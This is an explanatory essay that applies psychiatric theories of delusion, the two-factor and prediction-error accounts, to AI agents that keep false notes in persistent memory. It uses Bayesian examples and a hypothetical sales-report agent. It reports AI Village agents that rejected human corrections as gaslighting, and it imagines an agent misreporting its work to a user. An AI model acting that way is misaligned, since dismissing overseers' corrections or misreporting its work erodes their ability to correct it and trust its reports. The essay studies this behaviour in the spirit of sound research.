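# How long-running AI agents with persistent memory come to hold entrenched false beliefs

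## What a long-running agent remembers, and what counts as an entrenched false belief

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model writes an instruction for a tool, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new text. Some agents run for months. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that spend most of their time asleep, wake when an event arrives, work for a while, save information about what happened, and go back to sleep.

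An agent can save a false note and sometimes keeps it despite evidence against it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts how Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro came to write of a "hostile, intelligent adversary" at work in its computer. Two theories from psychiatry and philosophy about how people form and keep delusions, the two-factor account and the prediction-error account, might also apply to agents. Nobody seems to have tested either theory directly on a long-running agent, so any match is so far an inference from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes. How good that inference is depends a lot on how an agent's memory works and on what counts as a belief.

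### From one action to the next session

Picture an agent whose job is to compile a sales report every week. It has a spreadsheet, an email account and an export tool that turns the spreadsheet into a PDF. The agent is invented, but the machinery around it can be that of the AI Village, a public experiment in which a charity, the AI Digest, has had a group of agents working together on their own computers since April 2025. Going by the description that Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, gives of the cycle, the sales agent would go through these steps:

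1. The server sends the model a prompt. It contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own memory, and recent events, among them the agent's latest actions and the thoughts it wrote while taking them.
2. The model replies with a single action, say a call to the export tool.
3. The server executes the action and puts the result into the next prompt. This time the result is an error message.
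4. The model takes another action, and another. The record grows, and all of it has to fit in the context window, the text that the model can read at one moment.
5. After about 40 actions the server encourages the agent to "consolidate", which means writing down whatever it wants to keep. The sales agent writes that the export tool may be broken. The server adds the note to the end of the memory file.
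6. A new session begins. The model reads the memory file, with the new note in it, and most of the old transcript is gone from view.

Once the memory file passes a maximum length, the server prompts the agent to shorten it. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes a day that the operators devoted to memory, when one agent found that the server rejects rewrites of fewer than 7,500 characters. An agent can also ask a second model, which sees the full transcript, about past events, but it must first realise that there is something to ask about.

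Commercial systems implement memory in different ways. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, in which a model summarises a conversation that is nearing the limit of the context window, and a new window opens with the summary in place of the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with a fresh window and loads instructions that people wrote and notes that the model wrote for itself. Developers who build their own agents can let the model create, edit and delete files in a memory directory. The standing instruction for this feature, reproduced in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, requires the model to assume that its context window could vanish at any moment and to look at its memory before doing anything else, so the agent reads its old notes before it gathers new evidence.

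### What kind of thing the memory is

None of this changes the model itself. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, stay the same from the first session to the last. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the agent's choice of an action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\mathcal{I}$ is the standing instructions, both of which are constant. The probabilities from which the model draws its action $a_t$ at step $t$ can therefore change only with $o_t$, what the agent observes at that step, and $m_t$, what it has fetched from memory. Anything the sales agent has learned about its export tool since it started work is stored as text. Unlike with a human belief, a person with access to the file could find and delete that text.

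*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, sorts memory using terms with roots in cognitive psychology. Episodic traces record particular events (the export call failed on Monday), semantic facts state how things are (the export tool is broken), and procedural skills specify what to do (paste the table into the email instead). The survey also counts users' preferences as a separate kind. Luo and colleagues sort memory by how much a model has processed it, from raw logs, through corrected versions of a single episode, to general rules drawn from many episodes.

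Under either scheme, "the export tool is broken" goes beyond the error message that prompted it. The sentence reads the same whether the agent saw the fault, inferred it, guessed it or heard about it from another agent. The agent will later know the claim's provenance, meaning where it came from, only if someone or something recorded it. Without that record, the agent can't easily take the claim's age and origin into account. Ding and colleagues note that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence merely because the retrieval system matches it more closely to the current task.

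### Belief without a theory of mind

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, those representations need not be beliefs, just as a person can picture a flooded kitchen without believing that the kitchen is flooded. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state should meet before it counts as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use, meaning that the model draws on the state in producing its output.

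Checking those criteria requires access to the model's internals. Other researchers go by behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in counting a model as believing something if it consistently gives that answer when asked directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, treats consistent answers across various related questions as the sign of a belief. The most useful approach for agents is probably that of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances. The researchers tried this on screening for kidney disease, Werewolf (a party game of hidden roles) and forecasts of social science experiments, and concluded that it does help, at least in such settings and with highly capable models.

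Here, a belief is a claim that an agent states, stores and acts on. This definition leaves open whether the agent has a mind, and anyone with the logs and the memory file can check whether a claim meets it. The definition includes acting because a note can stay in memory without affecting what the agent does. One Village agent, Claude Opus 4.7, sent the same feedback twice although its memory contained a rule meant to prevent that. It concluded, in a message that AI Digest preserved, that rules in memory "don't run themselves".

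### When a false belief is entrenched

An entrenched false belief is a false claim that an agent stores, acts on across sessions and keeps despite contrary evidence that it has or could easily get. Suppose the sales agent's note becomes "the export tool is broken", though the tool has worked all along, and the agent pastes its tables into emails by hand for three weeks. It even opens a shared folder of PDFs that colleagues exported that morning, and writes that they must have a different version. This belief is clearly entrenched, and would be even if the agent had never seen the folder, because a single call to the tool would have shown that it worked.

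Ordinary false statements are much more common than entrenched false beliefs. If the agent remarks in mid-session that the tool can export only ten pages, and the remark disappears with the context window, that is a one-off hallucination with no further effect. It can become something worse if the agent saves it in its notes. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, describes agents that hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that no such document existed, they kept believing in it and treated the correction as gaslighting. An agent later recorded the episode in a history of the Village as the moment when the group chose its own experience over official pronouncements.

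An outdated note differs from an entrenched false belief. Suppose the tool really was broken on Monday and an engineer repaired it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the agent reads its note, tries the tool anyway, sees a PDF appear and corrects the note. It held a false belief for a day, with good reason, and dropped it at the first contrary evidence. If it had seen the PDF and left the note unchanged, the belief would have started to become entrenched. The difference is one of degree, and the definition doesn't say how many sessions or ignored observations make a belief entrenched.

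In two other cases, what an agent says differs from what it acts on. An agent that forgot the export might tell its user that the tool is broken while its own notes read "export not attempted". The notes show that this is a deliberate falsehood. Or, if a user asks for a ghost story set in the office, the agent might declare in character that the export tool is cursed, then export the report as usual. Such role-play becomes a belief only if the curse starts to affect how the agent does its actual work.

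Lastly, a model may have learned a falsehood in training, for instance from an old manual that gives the tool a limit it no longer has. Such a claim can be very persistent, but it is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model will produce it from the start. Emptying the memory file distinguishes it from a belief the agent acquired while working, which should disappear with the file unless the agent saved copies elsewhere or the same circumstances produce it again.

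### Borrowing a theory of delusion

The closest human counterpart to an entrenched false belief is a delusion. In 1913 the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers named three marks of delusion: the person feels certain, others can hardly correct the belief, and its content is false or impossible. He also warned that it would be superficial to describe delusions only as false beliefs that can't be corrected. The glossary of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, similarly defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite obvious proof against it and despite what almost everyone else thinks. The definition excludes ordinary beliefs of the person's culture. Someone with the Capgras delusion, for example, insists that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife.

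Philosophers have objected to most of the clauses. A man who is convinced without evidence that his neighbour spies on him might happen to be right, but his belief would seem just as unhealthy. For some delusions, it is hard to say what would count as proof to the contrary. The exemption for shared beliefs also rules out delusions held by a whole group, so it would awkwardly exclude the Village agents' belief about their missing document.

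An entrenched false belief, like a delusion, is false and survives contrary evidence. But the agent need not feel certain of it, and it can be about something mundane, such as an export tool. Calling it a delusion would also suggest that the agent is ill. Theories of delusion may still be useful, because they all include claims about cause and effect.

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show how a psychiatric theory can be applied to a language model. They used the network theory of mental disorder, which holds that symptoms sustain themselves by causing one another in a loop. They replaced the symptoms with patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to guilt, grandiosity and similar symptoms in text. Then they amplified one pattern during the first 25 steps of a 50-step task in which the model repeatedly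 answered the same questions about those symptoms. Related patterns also grew stronger, and many persisted after the amplification stopped. The experiment concerns depression and mania, and the researchers started the process artificially, so it isn't evidence that agents develop anything like delusions on their own. But the method is good because it keeps the theory's causal structure, doesn't assume that the model has experiences or a body, identifies the part of the model that fills each role, and produces predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

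Lee and colleagues chose the network theory partly because some of its rivals depend on subjective experience or biology. The delusion theories are harder to apply to agents. The two-factor account, for example, starts from an abnormal experience, so anyone applying it must replace that experience with something else, most obviously misleading input. It is an open question how much the theory still explains after that substitution.

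### How much one failed export should count

We need some idea of what the evidence supported before we can call a belief badly held. Suppose, for example, that before any call fails, there is a 5% chance that the export tool is broken. A broken tool fails on 90% of calls. A working tool fails on 18%, because the agent sometimes calls it wrongly, such as with a misspelt file name. The agent makes one call, and it fails.

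Bayes' rule gives the new probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 / 0.18 = 5. The old odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 5 gives new odds of 5 to 19, which is a probability of 5 / (5 + 19), or about 21%.

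Counting cases gives the same figure. Out of 1,000 agents, 50 have a broken tool, and 45 of those see a failure. The other 950 have a working tool, and 171 of them also see a failure. So 216 agents see a failure, but only 45 of them have a broken tool.

The agent's own mistakes account for most of this. If a working tool failed on just 1% of calls, the likelihood ratio would be 90, and a single failure would raise the probability that the tool is broken to about 83%. An agent that doesn't account for its own mistakes will therefore treat an error message as much stronger evidence of a broken tool than it is.

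If a second call succeeded, the probability that the tool is broken would fall from 21% to about 3%, lower than where it began. A broken tool succeeds 10% of the time and a working one 82% of the time, so a success has a likelihood ratio of about 0.12. This calculation assumes that the two calls are independent once one knows whether the tool works. At 21%, the evidence supports a note such as "export failed once, cause unknown, try again", because "the export tool is broken" would record as fact a claim with roughly one chance in five of being true.

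## The two-factor account of delusion

According to the two-factor account, two things have to go wrong before a person develops a delusion. Something abnormal suggests a false belief, and an impairment in the way the person evaluates beliefs stops them from rejecting it. Psychologists and philosophers developed the account mainly for delusions about a single theme. Their standard example is the Capgras delusion about impostors, for which the argument runs as follows:

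1. People with the Capgras delusion lack a bodily response that other people have to familiar faces.
2. The missing response explains what their belief is about, because a loved one's face affects them as a stranger's would.
3. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes also lack the response, yet they have no delusion.
4. So the missing response is not enough to cause the delusion, and the two groups must differ in some other way.
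5. They differ in how well they evaluate beliefs.

The last step is the weakest, because a contrast between two groups of patients can reveal that they differ without revealing how.

### A missing response to familiar faces

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates involuntary functions such as sweating and heartbeat, normally reacts more strongly to a familiar face than to a stranger's. The extra sweat makes the skin conduct electricity slightly better, which researchers can measure with electrodes on the fingers. People with prosopagnosia, who can't consciously recognise faces, may still show this reaction. In 1990 Ellis and Young proposed that the Capgras delusion was the reverse condition, in which patients recognise the face but their bodies don't react to it.

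Ellis, Young and colleagues tested the idea in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997) on five people with the delusion, five middle-aged members of the public and five psychiatric patients. In *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (2010), Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton cite this study and three others that found people with the delusion respond no differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces. Healthy people and psychiatric patients without delusions respond much more strongly to familiar faces.

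Another of the four studies, *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997), describes DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He was alert and fairly intelligent, but he regarded his father, and to a lesser degree his mother, as an impostor. "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor," he said, and he supposed that his real father might have hired the man to look after him. DS accepted both parents as genuine on the telephone and doubted them only when he saw them, so he hadn't forgotten them and wasn't generally confused.

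In three sessions over six weeks, Hirstein and Ramachandran showed DS photographs of family members, celebrities and strangers. His average skin conductance responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces were 0.12 and 0.03 microsiemens in the first session, 0.64 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each of six college students responded, on average, at least twice as strongly to familiar faces as to unfamiliar ones, and the difference was significant for five of them.

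These numbers are small. One of DS's sessions included only three familiar faces, and in the first session his average responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces differed in the normal direction by a factor of four. In the other two sessions he responded to strangers more strongly than any of the students did, so he seems to have responded to faces without responding differently to familiar ones. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, a paper on patients with dementia, describes the evidence for reduced responses as a handful of case studies. A later study by Ameller, Picard and colleagues (2017), *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia*, is consistent with them. It compared patients with and without disorders of familiarity, such as the Capgras delusion, and only those with the disorders failed to respond differently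 to familiar and unfamiliar faces.

### The same gap without the delusion

The missing response alone does not seem to be enough to cause the delusion, because some people apparently lack the response without having the delusion. In 1995, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio found that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. But these patients correctly identified their husbands, wives and other relatives. Coltheart and colleagues learned this from Tranel personally in 2008, so this observation, the most important in the argument, seems to be less well documented than the skin measurements.

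Langdon and Coltheart in 2000, and Davies, Coltheart, Langdon and Breen in 2001, helped to develop the two-factor account, which relies on such contrasts. If two groups share a suspected cause and only one shows the effect, the groups must differ in something else. Coltheart and colleagues later collected similar contrasts for other delusions, including these:

| What the person believes | Abnormal data that could suggest it | People with similar data and no delusion |
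|---|---|---|
| An impostor has replaced my wife (Capgras) | No extra bodily response to familiar faces | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| People I know are following me in disguise (Frégoli) | A strong bodily response even to strangers | A patient to whom strangers seem highly familiar |
| I am dead (Cotard) | No bodily response to anything | People with pure autonomic failure |
| Other people move my arm (alien control) | Voluntary movements no longer feel voluntary | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |
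| This arm is someone else's (somatoparaphrenia) | A paralysed left arm | Many people with left-sided paralysis |

The abnormal data for the Frégoli and Cotard delusions were conjectural, because nobody had measured the bodily responses of such patients. The table also shows why the account needs only one kind of second factor. The abnormal data differ between delusions and determine what each is about, while the same impairment in evaluating beliefs could contribute to all of them.

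Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, reports another reason for adding a second factor. A patient may know that he has had a stroke, that a stroke can alter his feelings, and that his belief is bizarre, yet still not blame the stroke. Hirstein and Ramachandran similarly ask why DS didn't conclude that the man was his father and that he himself no longer felt any warmth towards him. They suggest that a full Capgras delusion may require two lesions, one that disconnects the perception of faces from emotion and one that disables a consistency check in the right hemisphere of the brain.

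Many writers call the first factor an abnormal experience. Coltheart and colleagues prefer "abnormal data", because people aren't aware of what their autonomic nervous systems do, so a man can't notice that his has failed to react to his wife. In their view, the patient's first conscious event is the belief itself, "This person isn't my wife." The philosopher Garry Young objects in *On abductive inference and delusional belief* (2011) that the patient's experience is still part of the explanation. In *Amending the revisionist model*, Young proposes that the odd experience and the thought of an impostor occur together before the belief forms. Whichever view is right about patients, the account is easier to apply to AI agents if the first factor is abnormal data rather than an experience.

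### From the missing response to the belief

Coltheart and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain how the missing response leads to the belief. The patient has two hypotheses, that the woman in front of him is a stranger and that she is his wife. At the outset he gives the stranger hypothesis a probability of 1/100 and the wife hypothesis 99/100. The missing response has a probability of 999/1000 if she is a stranger, but only 1/1000 if she is his wife. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives

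$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{999}{1} = \frac{999}{99} \approx 10.1$$

The stranger hypothesis is now about ten times as probable as its rival, which gives it a probability of about 91%. On these numbers the patient has reasoned correctly, because his hypothesis explains the data so much better than the alternative that this outweighs its initial implausibility.

Applying the same rule to further evidence should then correct his belief. His friends tell him that the woman is his wife, she wears a ring engraved with his wife's initials, and she knows things about his past that only his wife could know. Suppose that this evidence has a probability of 90% if she is his wife and 1% if she is a stranger, figures that Coltheart and colleagues use to illustrate a related point. If he accepted the evidence, the odds that she is a stranger would be divided by 90, from 10.1 to about 0.11, which is a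 probability of about 10%.

Coltheart and colleagues suggest that the patients with frontal damage at first believe their spouse is a stranger, then give the belief up when they hear the evidence. The researchers say they know of no study that examined such patients early enough to check. The Capgras patients, by contrast, ignore the evidence or explain it away, often by citing imaginary differences between the "stranger" and their spouse. In Coltheart and colleagues' version of the account, this failure to revise a belief in response to new evidence is the second factor.

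The failure to revise beliefs is probably partial. After a stroke paralysed her left arm, a patient known as AR believed the arm was her mother's. When an examiner ran ice water into her left ear, a routine neurological test that activates parts of the right half of the brain, AR acknowledged the arm as her own. Two hours later the delusion was back. Coltheart and colleagues infer that her ability to revise beliefs was weak but not absent, and that the extra activation made it work for a while.

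A weakened ability to check beliefs would help explain why these patients are deluded about only one thing. Most odd thoughts pass quickly, so even a weak check can reject them, but the Capgras patient gets the same abnormal signal whenever he sees his wife. The weakened ability would also explain relapses. Family and doctors stop arguing with the patient once he gives in, but the abnormal signal continues, so the belief returns.

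DS relapsed too, although his father had gone along with the delusion instead of arguing against it. The father walked into his son's room, announced that he was the real father, and said he had sent the impostor away to China. DS seemed to accept this, but a week later he was claiming that the impostor had returned. His father's story had given him no reason to doubt that there had been an impostor.

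### How improbable is an impostor?

In *Delusional Inference* (2012), McKay objects that the starting probability of 1/100 is far too high. At that rate, a man who met his wife once a day would expect to find an impostor in her place more than three times a year. McKay tries 0.00027 instead, or about one impostor every ten years, which is still high. With the same likelihood ratio of 999, the probability of the stranger hypothesis reaches only 21%, and a man who reasons correctly goes on believing that the woman is his wife.

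Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the missing bodily response is stronger evidence than they assumed. A likelihood ratio of about 37,000 would bring the probability of an impostor back to 91%. McKay doubts that this would help, because if the bodily evidence is strong enough to overcome such a low starting probability and the wife's own protests, the word of friends should not overcome it either. This argument is mistaken, because new evidence has to overcome only the current odds, however they arose, and a likelihood ratio of 90 in the wife's favour is enough to reverse odds of ten to one. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2020), in *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory*, also point out that a competent impostor would claim to be the wife, so her protests are weak evidence, whereas friends have no such reason to lie.

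McKay's objection about timing is harder to answer. If the second factor is a failure to take in new evidence, a patient who already had it couldn't take in the missing response either, and would go on believing that his wife was his wife. The impairment would have to begin after the patient had formed the delusion but before anyone could talk him out of it. That seems very unlikely for people who acquire both factors from a single brain injury.

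McKay therefore gives the second factor a different job. Following an earlier suggestion by Stone and Young, McKay describes it as a bias towards explanatory adequacy, which means favouring whatever hypothesis best explains the data and neglecting how improbable it was beforehand. For two hypotheses, McKay's model replaces the starting probability $P$ with

$$P' = P - x\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

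where $x$ is the strength of the bias. At $x = 0$ the person follows Bayes' rule. At $x = 1$ every hypothesis starts at one half, and prior plausibility has no influence at all. McKay sets $x$ to just 0.02. The starting probability of an impostor rises from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, and the missing response then takes it to 91%, the figure that Coltheart and colleagues had reached without any bias.

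This bias is strikingly small. It makes an impostor 38 times as probable at the outset, but it would move a hypothesis that starts at 30% only to 30.4%. The formula therefore implies that a slightly biased person could reason sensibly about everyday matters and still reach a badly mistaken conclusion when strong data favour a far-fetched idea. The two factors can now arise in either order, and the account no longer requires that the frontal patients, who lack the bias, ever believed in an impostor.

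McKay's version is less good at explaining why the delusion lasts. Someone who favours the best explanation should give weight to the ring and the friends' testimony, because the wife hypothesis explains them best. With the figures used above, that evidence would lower the patient's confidence in the delusion from 91% to about 10%, as it would anyone else's. McKay would presumably answer that the bodily data are too salient for testimony to outweigh, but then the delusion lasts partly because of that salience, and not only because of the bias. A real patient may well have some of both the bias, which explains why they adopt the belief, and a failure to revise, which explains why they keep it.

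### Could a strange experience be enough?

In 1974 the psychologist Brendan Maher described a delusion as a hypothesis that a person devises to explain unusual perceptions, using the same kind of thinking as scientists and everyone else. His examples include people who heard a recurrent crackling in the wall or found the light from a window abnormally bright. Maher denied that delusions involve faulty reasoning, so on this one-factor account only the experience is abnormal. The first half of the Bayesian calculation by Coltheart and colleagues puts numbers on Maher's account, since their patient reaches 91% without making a mistake.

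Tranel's frontal patients are an obvious problem for Maher's account, but they may not refute it. Skin conductance measures a bodily reaction, not how striking the person finds its absence, so these patients might have a milder version of the same anomaly. McKay, a two-factor theorist, allows that the data in such cases may not have been salient enough to cross some threshold. If so, a single cause that varies in strength would explain why some patients become deluded and others don't.

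Levy describes a later one-factor account by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who treats the abnormal experience as a very large prediction error, a mismatch between what the brain expects and what it receives. In the delusion of alien control, for example, the patient feels his movement as externally controlled, rather than noticing an odd movement and inferring that an outside force caused it. He therefore needs no further error of reasoning to form the belief. Hohwy and Rajan also argue that if patients had a general problem with evaluating beliefs, ordinary visual illusions should leave them with false beliefs, and this doesn't seem to happen.

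Experiments on reasoning haven't settled the matter. McKay describes a study by Huq, Garety and Hemsley (1988) in which participants knew that one hidden jar held 85 red beads and 15 yellow ones, and that another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one jar until the participant decided which it was. Deluded participants decided sooner than others, nearly half of them after a single bead. If both jars were equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% probable, so someone who stops there may be reasoning correctly and be content with 85%. McKay notes that a first draw from equally likely jars can't show whether someone is reasoning correctly or neglecting prior probabilities.

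Levy also mentions evidence that deluded patients need more contrary evidence than other people to change a belief once they have formed it. That would fit Coltheart's version better than McKay's. But Levy regards the evidence for reasoning deficits as controversial overall. Many of these experiments also involved people with schizophrenia, whose delusions may differ from those that follow a brain injury.

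### What exactly is the second factor?

The most common complaint about the two-factor account is that its second factor is vague. Coltheart and colleagues concede that earlier descriptions of it as "defective belief evaluation" were not very informative. If a delusion is the only sign of the impairment, a theorist can attribute a second factor to exactly those patients who are deluded, and no observation could count against the account.

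Lancellotta and Bortolotti find theorists divided over what the second factor is and over whether it explains why people adopt a delusion or why they keep it. *What is Capgras delusion* (2022) describes the second factor in general terms, as impaired evaluation of hypotheses. In *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, Parrott suggests instead that people with the Capgras delusion regard more things as possible, given what they know, than other people do.

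One reply is that an argument can show that a second factor exists before anyone knows what it is. In *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) write that two-factor theories are basically committed to the claims that either factor can occur without the other and that the first is not enough to cause a delusion. If the abnormal data of Tranel's patients really were the same as those of deluded patients, they support both claims, whichever theory of the second factor is right.

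A better reply is to find evidence of the second factor that is independent of the delusion. Coltheart and colleagues propose damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe. Such damage is common in reports on deluded patients, and Tranel's patients didn't have it, but theorists still dispute whether it is specific to delusions. McKay suggests repeating the bead experiment with jars that are not equally likely and a reward for accuracy. This would measure how far a person neglects prior probabilities without mentioning the subject of their delusion.

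A functional description of the two factors may be most useful for artificial systems. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) compares the brain to a machine-learning method in which one network, the generator, imitates real data and another, the discriminator, tries to tell the imitations from the real data. A faulty generator would supply abnormal content, and a faulty discriminator would accept it as real. Gershman calls the implications for psychology highly speculative, but the comparison describes both factors without referring to any part of the brain.

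### What the accounts predict for an agent

None of these theorists was writing about AI agents, but their accounts imply different results for such agents. Suppose two copies of the agent that compiles the weekly sales report read a status page that wrongly lists the export tool as out of service. One copy evaluates its beliefs well, and the other's ability to do so is impaired in some way. Later, both see a PDF that a colleague exported that morning.

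If two agents read the same strongly misleading page and only one has impaired judgement, the two-factor account implies that only the impaired agent should end up with an entrenched false belief. On Maher's account, both should, because the page is enough to mislead a good reasoner. The accounts agree about the impaired agent, so an experiment to distinguish them needs to give strongly misleading input to agents that evaluate beliefs well.

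The two versions of the two-factor account also differ on when a sound agent and an impaired one would diverge. If Coltheart and colleagues are right, both agents may write "the export tool is out of service" in their notes and diverge only when the PDF turns up. The sound agent then deletes the note, while the impaired one writes that the colleague must have a different version. If McKay is right, they can diverge at once. After the single failed export in the earlier example, an agent that followed Bayes' rule would put the probability of a broken tool at 21%, while one that ignored prior probabilities would put it at 83%. Nobody seems to have observed the frontal patients early enough to tell which version is right, but an agent's logs would record when each note appeared.

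Another advantage of such an experiment over studies of patients is that researchers can give two agents exactly the same text, whereas they can only assume that two people with different brain injuries receive the same abnormal data. They would still need to measure the second factor separately, for instance by planting a false note about an unrelated matter and checking whether the agent corrects it when the evidence changes. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of inferring the impairment from the belief it is meant to explain.

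The two-factor account also predicts that removing either factor before the belief forms should prevent it. An accurate status page would give the impaired agent no misleading evidence to misjudge, and better evaluation would let it recover from a misleading page. On Maher's account, only the accurate page would help.

Ending an existing belief is less simple. Improving how the agent evaluates its beliefs should work if it then meets contrary evidence. Correcting the status page might not work, because an agent that can't revise its beliefs could keep the old note after the page has changed. If a user talks the agent out of its belief while the page is still wrong, Coltheart and colleagues' explanation of relapses implies that the belief should return once the user's correction leaves the context window.

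## The prediction-error account of delusion

The two-factor account came mostly from studies of people whose brain injuries left them with a single strange belief. The prediction-error account is primarily about schizophrenia, in which delusions can spread over many subjects. It attributes these delusions to a fault in how patients learn from surprises. Learning from surprises corrects false beliefs in most people, but on this account it creates them in these patients and keeps them in place.

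### Learning from surprises

A prediction error is the difference between what someone expected and what they observed. In a task common in this research, volunteers play an allergist who has to work out which foods make a patient, Mr X, ill. Suppose the allergist rates his expectation of a reaction from 0 (it won't happen) to 1 (it certainly will) and revises it after each meal:

$$\text{new expectation} = \text{old expectation} + \alpha \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old expectation})$$

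The outcome is 1 if Mr X has a reaction and 0 if he doesn't. The learning rate, $\alpha$, sets how much of the error the allergist corrects each time. At a rate of 0.5, three reactions to bananas raise the expectation from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The error shrinks with each reaction, and after ten it is almost zero.

Now Mr X eats bananas and mushrooms together and has another reaction. The allergist already expected one because of the bananas, so the prediction error is close to zero and he learns almost nothing about mushrooms, an effect psychologists call blocking. But suppose the allergist's brain generates an error signal of 0.6 although nothing unexpected has happened. His expectation that mushrooms cause a reaction then rises from 0 to 0.3, and he begins to suspect them without any evidence that they are to blame.

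In *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*, Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016) revisit their 2007 proposal that delusions begin with misplaced prediction-error signals, which would give a person a compelling sense that the world had changed and make unrelated events seem connected. Bortolotti and Miyazono give the example of someone who notices the colours of the doors along a street, wonders if the pattern has a reason, and concludes that an unknown organisation is sending a secret message. The proposal also fits some pharmacology, because midbrain dopamine cells carry prediction-error signals and the usual drugs for psychosis block dopamine receptors.

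### How much a surprise should count

A fixed learning rate treats all surprises alike, but a glimpse in the dark should change a belief less than a clear view. Later versions of the account therefore include precision, the reliability that a person (or a brain) assigns to a source of information. In statistics it is one divided by the variance. The update becomes

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times (\text{observation} - \text{old estimate})$$

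$$K = \frac{\text{precision of the observation}}{\text{precision of the observation} + \text{precision of the old estimate}}$$

Suppose a man rates his neighbour's hostility at 0 out of 10, and then the neighbour gives him a look that he reads as a 10. If he considers the look as reliable as his old estimate, $K$ is 1/2 and the estimate moves to 5. If he considers it nine times as reliable, $K$ is 9/10 and the estimate moves to 9. The look is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much he trusts it.

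The belief also becomes harder to change, because the precisions add up. If the old estimate had a precision of 1 and the look a precision of 9, the new estimate has a precision of 10. Suppose the man then has ten friendly meetings with his neighbour and reads each as a 0 with a precision of 1. His estimate falls only to 4.5. If he had also given the look a precision of 1, the same meetings would have lowered his estimate to 0.8. One misjudgement of reliability can therefore produce a belief quickly and leave it fairly rigid, even if the man correctly judges all the evidence that follows.

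### What brain scans found

The study that did most to establish the account appeared in 2007. As Bortolotti and Miyazono describe it, Corlett and others scanned the brains of people with delusions and healthy volunteers while the participants learned which foods caused allergic reactions. Earlier work had linked part of the right prefrontal cortex to prediction errors. In the healthy group, this region was much more active when a prediction failed than when it came true. In the deluded group the difference was smaller, as if events they had correctly predicted also surprised them.

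Corlett and colleagues add that the abnormality was greater in patients with more severe delusions. The same patients also had abnormal signals when they learned about rewards in a second task, but only the frontal signal from the allergy task correlated with the severity of their delusions.

A patient who wasn't following the task would also respond similarly to right and wrong predictions, so inattention might explain some of this result. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* (2012) found that prediction-error signals in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, correlated with delusion-like beliefs in healthy people. Illness and medication are less likely to explain that finding. Both studies are correlational, so neither can show that the unusual signals came before the beliefs.

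### Different learning problems for different beliefs

More recent work suggests there is more than one kind of learning problem. Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024), in *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, gave two tasks to 452 people, 181 of whom were at high risk of psychosis. One was the allergy task. In the other, participants repeatedly chose among three decks of cards to win points, and the best deck changed occasionally without warning.

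The 65 participants with high paranoia, the unfounded belief that others intend harm, often abandoned a deck just after it had paid out. In the allergy task, they learned too much about the food that blocking should have made irrelevant and too little about the other foods. A low learning rate can explain both allergy results. At a rate of 0.1 rather than 0.5, ten reactions to bananas raise the expectation only to 0.65, so when the mushrooms appear, the allergist still has an error of 0.35 to attribute to them.

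The pattern was different in the 113 people with the strongest conviction in other odd beliefs, such as the belief that events carry a special personal message. They too learned about the redundant food, but they learned normally about the comparison food. They seem to have divided the blame for a reaction among all the foods eaten.

The differences were modest, about a third of a standard deviation for the redundant food. The two groups overlapped, and those with strong conviction in other beliefs also switched decks more than the rest, so the division is imperfect. The participants had delusion-like beliefs, not necessarily delusions. Still, the study addresses a gap in the 2007 proposal, which offered a reason why people form strange beliefs but did little to explain why one person fears persecutors and another finds messages in door colours.

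### Why the belief might grow stronger each time

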